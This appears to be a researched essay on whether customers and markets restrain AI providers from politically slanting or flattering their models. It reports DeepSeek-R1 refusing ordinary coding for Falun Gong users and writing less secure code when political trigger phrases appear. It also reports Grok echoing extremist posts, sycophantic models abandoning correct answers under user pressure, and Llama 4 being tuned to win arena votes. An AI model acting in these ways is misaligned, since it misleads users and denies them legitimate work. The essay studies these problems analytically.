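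GSM8K is a narrow test of ability. The researchers didn't test coding, work with long legal documents or the ability to follow complicated instructions, which are closer to what businesses buy. The right-leaning model may also have become less consistent. When the researchers reversed the order of the two options, its majority choice changed on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model. This may only reflect where the model ended up, since reordering the options is more likely to change the choice of a model near the middle than of one with a strong slant. The left-leaning model, which was far from the middle, changed its choice on only 4%.

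Graham and colleagues also tried to limit the spread by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and was still significantly slanted on all ten subjects tested, while the right-leaning model was still significantly slanted on only two. When they trained Gemma-3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, on the same economics datasets, its slant shifted in the same directions but by less.

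### Instructions and filters

Ideological slant appears to be easier to contain with prompting than with fine-tuning. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions instead of fine-tuning on them, it shifted almost as far on economics as the fine-tuned model did. With the right-leaning examples, it shifted little on most other subjects. But instructions may add little when a model has already been fine-tuned on political positions. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested such models and found that explicit political prompts made only a marginal difference.

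Chinese models are the best-studied commercial products with a deliberate political slant. Some of that slant comes from software around the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through the company's own service, and some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics with those of other, mostly Western, models. R1 consistently differed from them, but a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, both copies answered much like the other models.

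These results suggest that a provider can confine a slant to one subject and, to some extent, to one way of using the model. The slant can still make the product useless for that subject, which a history teacher would discover quickly but an engineer might never notice. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen newer models on requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless political claims but only 18% of those about China. For ten of the nineteen models, the drop was less than 10 percentage points.

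xAI's Grok shows how an instruction can go wrong in public. In July 2025 the company changed the standing instructions for Grok's account on the social network X, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and later apologised. It blamed an update to the software around the model, active for about 16 hours, which had left Grok too ready to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

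xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault. If so, Grok can't have forgotten any mathematics or programming, and withdrawing the update was enough to undo the change. The model might still have worked less well while the instructions were in force, but xAI's explanation gave no test scores with and without them. The strong scores that it announced a day later belonged to a new model, Grok 4, and don't fill the gap.

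Hanania took xAI's troubles as evidence that developers can't steer a model politically without ruining it. The July episode supports a narrower claim, that a loosely worded instruction can make a model behave far more extremely than the company wanted. It doesn't show whether Grok became worse at writing code. It is also hard to separate the effect of a political slant from the effect of imitating the users who were writing to Grok.

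### Political words and insecure code

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike claims in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that a political slant damaged paid work. It gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions. The phrase might mention a financial institution, Taiwan or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the results.

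Without any such phrase in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's introduction gives the increase as "up to 50%", but here it was 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate.

That example is weaker evidence than it looks. R1 attempted each of the 50 tasks five times for each phrase, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs out of 250, about 20 more than usual. CrowdStrike tested 120 phrases. If none of them made a difference, and the original rate also came from 250 programs, chance alone would produce one or two gaps this large. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, which would be better evidence, but it gives no averages for them.

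Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. That is good enough for finding large differences but leaves room for error in small ones. The report also gives the Western models' flaw rates only for instructions without political phrases, so readers can't tell whether any model would write somewhat worse code for a control system in Tibet, perhaps because the setting is unusual.

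R1's refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In its reasoning, R1 sometimes called the group sensitive, decided to focus on the technical side and wrote a detailed plan, but then gave a one-line refusal. The political slant clearly spoiled ordinary programming here, though only for certain customers.

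CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training led R1 to associate certain names with bad qualities, and that those names now trigger other bad behaviour. Researchers had already found that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Here the effect would run the other way, with political training unintentionally leading to insecure code. CrowdStrike says it can't confirm this explanation. It sells security software, and no independent team appears to have repeated its test.

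If the finding holds, it fits the view that ideological slant does hidden damage to other work better than the view that the market restrains slant. CrowdStrike describes R1 as a very capable coding model when prompts contain no sensitive words, so a general coding test would miss the problem, as would most customers.

### Taking the slant out again

If political training weakened R1's reasoning, removing it might improve the model. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a version of R1 without the censorship in early 2025. The newsletter article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that China censors and the company collected 40,000 user prompts about them. Perplexity wrote factual answers with step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on them. By Perplexity's count, the original model censored its answers to about 85%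 of sensitive queries, and the new version censored none.

Perplexity says on the information page for its model *R1 1776* that mathematics and reasoning stayed on par with the original model. The two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point on three of the four public tests the company used. On the fourth, AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 questions, the scores were 79.8% and 80.96%, a gap of about a third of a question.

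An outside test at first contradicted this. *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, by sszymczyk, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported the results of giving DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity's version of it quizzes about family trees. The models did equally well when the family had 8 people, but with 64 people the original got 78% right and Perplexity's version 20.5%. This looked like the damage a critic of political fine-tuning would expect, since the loss appeared only on the harder problems.

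A fault in Perplexity's servers had caused the loss. The model's reasoning would begin normally, then lose its spaces and lapse into capitals and misspelled words. A copy that Perplexity ran separately scored 77.5% on the 64-person quizzes. After the company repaired its service, sszymczyk repeated the test, found the problem gone, and saw almost no difference between the two models even with 128 people. This is one person's test of one kind of reasoning. He ran the repeat on free credits from Perplexity, though he had also been the first to report the loss.

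So the political training doesn't seem to have been limiting R1's reasoning. The comparison can't show whether DeepSeek did lasting damage when it first added the slant, because fine-tuning on political questions would not necessarily repair it. Testing for such damage would require the version of R1 from just before its political training, if that training was a separate stage.

The removal was also less complete than it seemed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model, both in its normal form and compressed to store each weight with less precision. The normal version answered questions on ten groups of topics that the compressed one refused, so the old refusals had evidently survived in the weights, and a small loss of precision could bring them back. Perplexity had tested the normal version but used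 the compressed one in its paid service, a mistake it had fixed by 8 April 2025.

CrowdStrike's experiment would also be worth repeating on R1 1776. If political training caused the insecure code, a version that answers freely about Tibet should write safer programs for Tibetan customers than the original does. If the flaws remained, either the unusual phrases caused them or the damage from political training persisted after the censorship was removed.

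### When slant changes the facts

Two people can agree on all the numbers in a tax cut and still describe it differently, one as relief for families and the other as a gift to the rich. This kind of slant affects tone and values but introduces no factual errors. A customer who wants the numbers may dislike the language, but the answer is still nearly as useful to him. The model would be less useful if the slant changed the numbers.

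*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of four models' replies to 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. The reviewers found Communist Party propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also made factual errors in 34% of its answers. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. Those six evidently still had the knowledge, so their developers had changed when the models used it rather than erasing it.

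Accuracy can also depend on which side a model argues for. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models promote opposing candidates to voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Petrova (2025) notes in *AI can change political opinions* that both sides' models had the same instructions to stay factual. In all three countries, the models that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

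A Perplexity model with search access scored the accuracy of more than 8,000 messages about the American election from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues fitted a trend to those scores, which gives an average of about 88 for the first message supporting Kamala Harris and 53 for the first supporting Donald Trump. By the fourth message, the fitted averages were about 92 and 83, so most of the gap came from the opening messages.

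The rise in accuracy on both sides counts against AISI's suggestion that persuasive models run out of reliable facts. But these models weren't instructed to include as many facts as possible, and four messages may be too few for them to run out.

The gap may come from the models' training text. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior researchers, thinks the gap mirrors a pattern that researchers have often seen on social media, where right-leaning users post inaccurate material more often than left-leaning ones do. A model that has learned to argue as a candidate's supporters do would repeat their mistakes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) similarly points to imbalances in what the models "know".

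The candidates may be part of the cause of the gap. Praising a politician's honesty is harder for a model if his record is poor, whatever his party. The gap also appears in Canada and Poland, so Trump alone is unlikely to explain it, but three elections are a small sample of right-leaning politicians.

The fact-checker might also score one side more harshly. Some of its verdicts mix facts with values. It gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, and it called the second subjective and heavily biased. Few of the claims in either passage could be checked. If models tend to open with general praise and the checker rates praise of Trump as less believable, part of the gap reflects the checker's political judgement.

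Lin and colleagues tested whether the Perplexity fact-checker was politically biased. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62. The researchers also showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. The average response to every verdict leaned towards agreement, but the agreement was mild, at 4.37 on a six-point scale. Agreeing with a verdict one has just read is also easier than reaching it alone. A large bias in the checker looks unlikely, but a small one could remain.

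No single company's policies can explain the gap. Lin and colleagues had twelve other models write opening messages to 400 of the American participants, and found a similar difference between the sides. The twelve included models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, the French company Mistral and xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned for Trump.

Post-training might still be responsible if most developers do it in much the same way. An assistant that has moved close to the typical strong Democrat may have had less practice at making an accurate case for the other side. Researchers could test this with Graham's models by having the original GPT-4.1 and its right-leaning copy argue for both candidates and then checking the claims. If the copy made a more accurate case for Trump, the lean from post-training would be a likely cause of the gap, which a company could then reduce by changing that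 training. If the copy did no better, or became more confident in the same false claims, the cause would more probably be the training text or the candidates' records, which are much harder for a developer to change.

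## Whether customers notice the loss and leave

Customers can restrain a provider only if they get a worse answer, discover that it was worse, blame the assistant and go elsewhere. A voter who hears an inaccurate case for a candidate may never find out that it was inaccurate, and so would have no reason to leave.

Only some of the customers who get bad advice find out, fewer blame the assistant, and fewer still cancel. As an invented example, suppose an assistant has 10,000 subscribers, and new tuning causes it to give 1,000 of them bad advice on something important during the year. If 300 find out, 150 blame the assistant and 30 cancel, the company loses 0.3% of its subscribers. If the same tuning persuades an extra 1% to renew, the company still ends up with more subscribers than it would have had without the tuning. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time.

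### Which errors come to light

| Task | What would expose a wrong answer | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Code that must run | A crash or a failed test | Seconds to days |
| Accounts that must balance | Totals that don't match | Minutes |
| A legal citation | A search for the case | Minutes, if anyone looks |
| Medical advice | A later diagnosis | Weeks or years, if ever |
| Advice about a quarrel | Nothing definite | Usually never |
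| A political question | A source the user trusts more | Usually never |

Some errors stay hidden even in the first two rows. Insecure code still runs, and a set of accounts can balance with an expense in the wrong category. Further down the table, a patient may recover despite bad advice and credit the assistant. With personal advice, there may be no agreed answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he thinks he did something wrong and is told that he did what was right for him. The reply flatters him even though it contradicts what he said.

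People can also miss an error when a definite answer exists. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind some number sequences. The rule was that the numbers were even. People who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds, by an average of 5.4 points. Among people who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate in the GPT group. The paper's explanation is that a sycophantic assistant supplies examples that fit the user's guess, so someone who suspects multiples of four sees more multiples of four and has no reason to reconsider.

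Customers also rarely see the less slanted assistant that a company could have sold them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet on tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to it did 0.12 standard deviations better than those who had decided alone. A customer who compares a slanted assistant with no assistant therefore has good reason to keep it.

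### Whether people can tell they are being flattered

Flattery is fairly easy to spot in somebody else's conversation. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read chats between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot's behaviour. They gave higher sycophancy scores to chatbots told to agree and flatter than to those told to challenge the user. They tended to think badly of chatbots that seemed eager to please and well of those that seemed excited to talk. Uncritical agreement had no such clear effect on their opinion.

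The loss seems harder to notice from inside the conversation. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Nobody had told them to expect a difference, and half noticed none. Participants felt that they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot and that it had offered more alternative ideas, but their ratings of each chatbot's helpfulness and reliability didn't reflect this. The experiment was too small and its sessions too short to show how many regular users would eventually notice.

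Some people mistake agreement for fairness. In the experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often with a sycophantic model as with a critical one. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

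A chatbot's tone affects whether its agreement looks suspicious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), which used conversations about driverless cars, reports that agreement seemed authentic and raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral. A company that wants to avoid complaints could therefore cut the compliments but keep the agreement.

Reducing flattery would do little for users' judgement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on decisions better than its agreeableness did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje's team similarly found that a one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. Flattery is easier for users to notice than a missing argument, which they would have to know already.

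### What people choose

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the model 6–9% more. In the first imagined-dispute experiment and the live one, they also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations.

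In the live experiment, the sycophantic model had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and the other model to treat it as "morally unacceptable". The experiment had no neutral model, so users may have preferred the sycophantic one partly because they disliked being scolded, possibly unfairly.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

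Longer use didn't put people off the sycophantic chatbot. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, the same team assigned some of them to one of the three styles for twelve conversations. The topics were ones where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it more helpful than users of the neutral one rated theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. Drop-out rates didn't differ significantly between the styles, but the researchers paid participants to finish, so this is weak evidence of who would have cancelled a subscription.

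In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions and measured how often it still gave the right answer after a simulated user argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions and rated that version on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the one that put accuracy first.

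| Instructions | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Right answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree with the user | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most agreeable version abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet users were about as satisfied with it as with the ordinary one. But the users were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to notice an error. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, and either change could explain the accurate version's low ratings. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever of the four versions gave the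 feedback, so there was no detectable loss for those users to notice.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that users slightly disliked extra flattery. Their more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, compared with 62% for the less sycophantic one. Users found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. They had some reason to be honest about whether they wanted it again, because one such choice determined a later conversation for a random 1% of participants.

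The experiments compared sycophancy with different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people like it. Cheng's team compared it with disapproval. Because ordinary models lean towards flattery, Ibrahim's team added a step to remove validating language from the comparison model's replies. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an ordinary model's level of sycophancy and increased it. Together, the results suggest that users like about as much agreement as current assistants provide, dislike getting less, and gain nothing from more.

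On that reading, a company should expect its assistant's user ratings to fall if it makes the assistant much less sycophantic, but not to rise if it makes it more so. The market so far is consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. However, they scored only first replies, and the FIGS tests showed that models often give in later in the conversation.

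### Llama 4 and tuning for votes

Chatbot Arena lets visitors compare two anonymous models and turns their votes into a score like a chess rating. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can overfit their models to the questions and formats popular on the site.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but the public couldn't download that version. On 8 April the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They changed their rules and added the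 released version, which came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it finished below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The operators also published more than 2,000 of the custom version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the custom version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta evidently could win many more votes with the same family of models, at least partly through a livelier style. Outsiders can't tell how much the style contributed, because Meta may have changed other things too. A fall of thirty places can also exaggerate the difference, since many models have similar scores and a modest drop in votes puts a model below all of them.

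Meta said in its announcement that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of standard tests, yet voters ranked the released version below GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times, so the two comparisons may not involve the same version. Still, visitors to the site usually judge a single exchange and don't have to check whether anything in it is true. Their votes measure which answers people like at first, so a company could win more votes without improving its answers.

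The case also gives some support to the market-restraint view. Users raised questions within days, the operators released the evidence, and Meta got a lot of bad publicity. But the people who noticed the problem were enthusiasts comparing two public versions of a model, and an assistant that exists only on a company's servers offers no second version to compare. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found wider problems with the leaderboard's reliability, some of which may have resulted from concessions to large providers. Customers who rely on a public ranking may therefore need someone to check the ranking too.

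### The loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model back. Four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save the model. In 402 of them (27%), the writer expressed some kind of attachment to it, such as companionship. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others complained that they had spent months learning the model's quirks and building work around them, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

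*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, including one from a user who had cried all morning over the loss of a friend. Some users didn't accept that the new model was smarter, and one complained that it "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". So the backlash included people who knowingly put warmth above ability and people who thought they had lost both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the backlash as grief over a lost attachment instead of a rational judgement about capability, which fits the first group better than the second.

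Much of the argument was about how OpenAI had behaved. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 11% discussed the campaign, and 10% discussed users' rights and AI governance.

People who post about a model are not a representative sample of its users. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o for good, only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. That figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves, but it is still far below what the volume of protest might suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 without knowing which, and they wanted the same chatbot again 5.6 percentage points more often after talking to GPT-5.2. The chats lasted three minutes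 and covered topics such as savings and the price of coffee, so they don't show which model a lonely person would prefer.

TechRadar reported calls to cancel subscriptions, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February anyway, saying that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had dealt with most of the concerns. A week before it announced the retirement, OpenAI had made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, as the protesters wanted. Customers can evidently influence a provider without leaving, and in this case they pushed it towards a warmer model.

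### Complaints, tests and switching

Other customers dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied posts by ChatGPT users and found many complaints about automatic praise, such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Some users had tested the model by pretending to be somebody else, and others had given the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and received criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. This comparison takes a minute or two, so a suspicious user can easily find a more candid assistant. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so their posts don't show how many users do, and those who tried a rival may not have switched to it.

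There should be buyers for a candid product. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. In Ibrahim's three-way choice, people who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A candid product wouldn't have to be cold, since an instruction to be accurate and considerate reduced both flattery and tactlessness in the FIGS experiments. But it would have to compete with existing products that can be adjusted, such as ChatGPT, which already lets users choose a different style and tone. Customers who are tired of compliments can change that setting instead of leaving, although a plainer tone won't necessarily restore the arguments that the model leaves out.

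Businesses can notice a loss more easily than private users because they can test for it. Suppose a law firm keeps 200 past questions with known answers and runs them again whenever its provider updates the model. If the old version got 10% wrong and the new one gets 17% wrong, mistakes rise from 20 to 34. That increase is about the average in the warmth study, and it is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. To detect a 2-point rise with the same confidence, the firm would need about 2,000 questions. Some would have to come from upset or mistaken clients, whom standard tests leave out. A private user who checks 20 answers a month would find two mistakes before the 7-point rise and three or four after it, a difference he couldn't distinguish from bad luck.

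A firm that finds a loss still has to decide whether switching providers is worth the trouble. OpenAI gives organisations temporary access to some older models while they adapt their workflows and custom assistants to the new ones (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Switching to another company's model probably takes more work than switching between two of OpenAI's, so a firm may accept a small loss even after measuring it.

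## What different business models reward

How much money a provider loses by giving worse answers depends on who pays for the model and what they are paying for. A law firm that measures a rise in its AI assistant's mistakes can threaten to stop paying. Someone who uses a free assistant can only withhold their attention, which the provider may be selling to advertisers.

| Income or motive | What brings the provider more of it | Whose dissatisfaction hurts |
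|---|---|---|
| Sales to businesses and developers | Work that the buyer can use | The buyer's, who may not be the person talking to the model |
| Consumer subscriptions | Renewals and upgrades | The subscriber's |
| Advertising or commission | Attention, clicks and purchases | That of users who leave and advertisers who follow them |
| An owner's or state's political aims | Changed or reinforced opinions | Anyone's, but only as far as the owner cares about revenue |

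Most large providers have more than one source of income. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said business and consumer products each contributed about half, according to the Chinese news report by 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion.

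### Selling to businesses

The market-restraint view is strongest for business customers, because they can test a model before they pay. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the company's growth to demand for its newer models and enterprise products. This suggests that customers were paying for ability, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a slight bias in the models.

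In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and said it earned its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to maximise the time people spent with Claude, even though the most useful conversation might be short. It said it would explain its reasons if it ever changed this policy. According to the constitution it published in January and uses in training, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Anthropic can afford such promises more easily than OpenAI can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as showing that it is profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

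The business that buys a model is often not the one talking to it. A law firm wants correct answers for its own use, while a shop wants its customers to buy its products. OpenAI charges developers by usage, so a shop's chatbot that misleads customers earns OpenAI as much per message as one that doesn't, at least until the shop loses customers over it. Selling to businesses rewards a provider for serving the buyer, which includes making the model good at persuading the buyer's customers if the buyer wants that.

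A provider that depends on business customers can still end up with a persuasive model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's were the most persuasive. This isn't evidence that Anthropic tuned them to persuade, but it fits the view that a model can be persuasive without losing much general usefulness.

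### Selling subscriptions

A flat monthly fee gives a provider mixed incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays £20 a month and each conversation costs the provider 5p in computing. The provider keeps £15 from a subscriber who has 100 conversations and £5 from one who has 300. The most profitable customer renews every month and hardly uses the product, so on this arithmetic the provider should want conversations to be short.

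Subscribers who hardly use a product tend to cancel it. A provider that wants to predict renewals will probably track how often people come back and how they rate the answers, and may end up training its model on both. This would reward flattery, which users rate well. A company that sells a companion app has even less reason for restraint, because its product is the relationship itself.

Free users also matter because they may subscribe later. OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter and 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. It gained about 22 million paying users that quarter. An assistant attracts more subscribers when people like it enough to reach the free version's limits, whether they like it for its accuracy or its compliments.

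### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company announced that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which it was extending to 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

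Friar said in early December that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annualized rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. The higher figure may be a seasonal peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue would be $40 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so advertising supplies roughly 5% to 7.5% of it. That share is small but has grown fast, and OpenAI needs the money. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes a description of the company as "far off from profitability".

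OpenAI's stated rules keep advertising apart from the assistant. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads don't influence answers and appear only to adults on the Free and Go plans, labeled and separate from the answer. OpenAI doesn't allow them near conversations about health or politics. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an ad, but not what anyone said.

If OpenAI keeps to this, it can earn money from influence without changing the model that answers questions, because a separate system decides which advertisement to show. In February, that system matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user had responded to before. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October a custom language model was interpreting what the user wanted over several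 turns and running an auction among advertisers. Tuning that system for clicks can't make the assistant forget anything, for the same reason that re-ranking can't, so any restraint on the tuning has to come from something other than damage to the assistant.

Advertising still gives OpenAI an interest in longer and more frequent conversations, because they create more chances to show advertisements. In the principles it published in January, the company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Reece, a blogger, doubted that the promise would be easy to keep once advertising made money. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* called the promise a notable departure from what most ad-supported platforms do. But it covers only time spent, so a company could train on return visits, messages sent or thumbs-up ratings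 without breaking it.

In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it gave no figures. Trust is also a poor way to detect bias, since people tend to trust a flattering or one-sided assistant at least as much as a candid one. A better test would be to ask a Free account and an ad-free paid account the same few thousand questions, and have experts compare the answers without knowing which account produced them. If both accounts use the same model, the comparison would reveal any consistent lean towards advertisers' products.

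Commission gives a provider a stronger incentive than advertising does to make its model persuasive, because the provider earns more only when somebody buys, rather than when somebody sees an ad. El and Zou trained their simulated salesmen on the same signal, whether somebody bought. Returns would limit the gain if the provider had to pay back its commission.

### Owners and states with political aims

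A provider with a political aim may accept losses that a purely commercial provider would not. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, an episode that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recall in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and whoever made the change was evidently not trying to give users the answers they wanted.

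China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company that offered an unslanted model would risk losing its whole home market, which would hurt it more than losing the customers who dislike the slant. The less censored copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's service suggests that the same company can drop some of the restrictions abroad.

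### When tuning pays

A simple inequality shows how these differences affect a provider's choice:

tuning pays if g > a × d × L

Here g is the share of revenue the provider gains from the tuning, a is the added error rate, d is the share of added errors that customers detect, and L is the share of revenue the provider loses per unit of detected error. If L is 1, one more detected error per hundred answers costs 1% of revenue.

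In this example, a is 0.074, the average increase in errors on plain questions in the warmth study. The other numbers are invented. The tuning raises revenue by 2%, so g is 0.02, and L is 1. If customers detect 10% of the added errors, the provider loses 0.074 × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.7% of its revenue, and the tuning pays. If they detect 80%, it loses 5.9% and the tuning doesn't pay. The provider breaks even when customers detect about 27% of the added errors.

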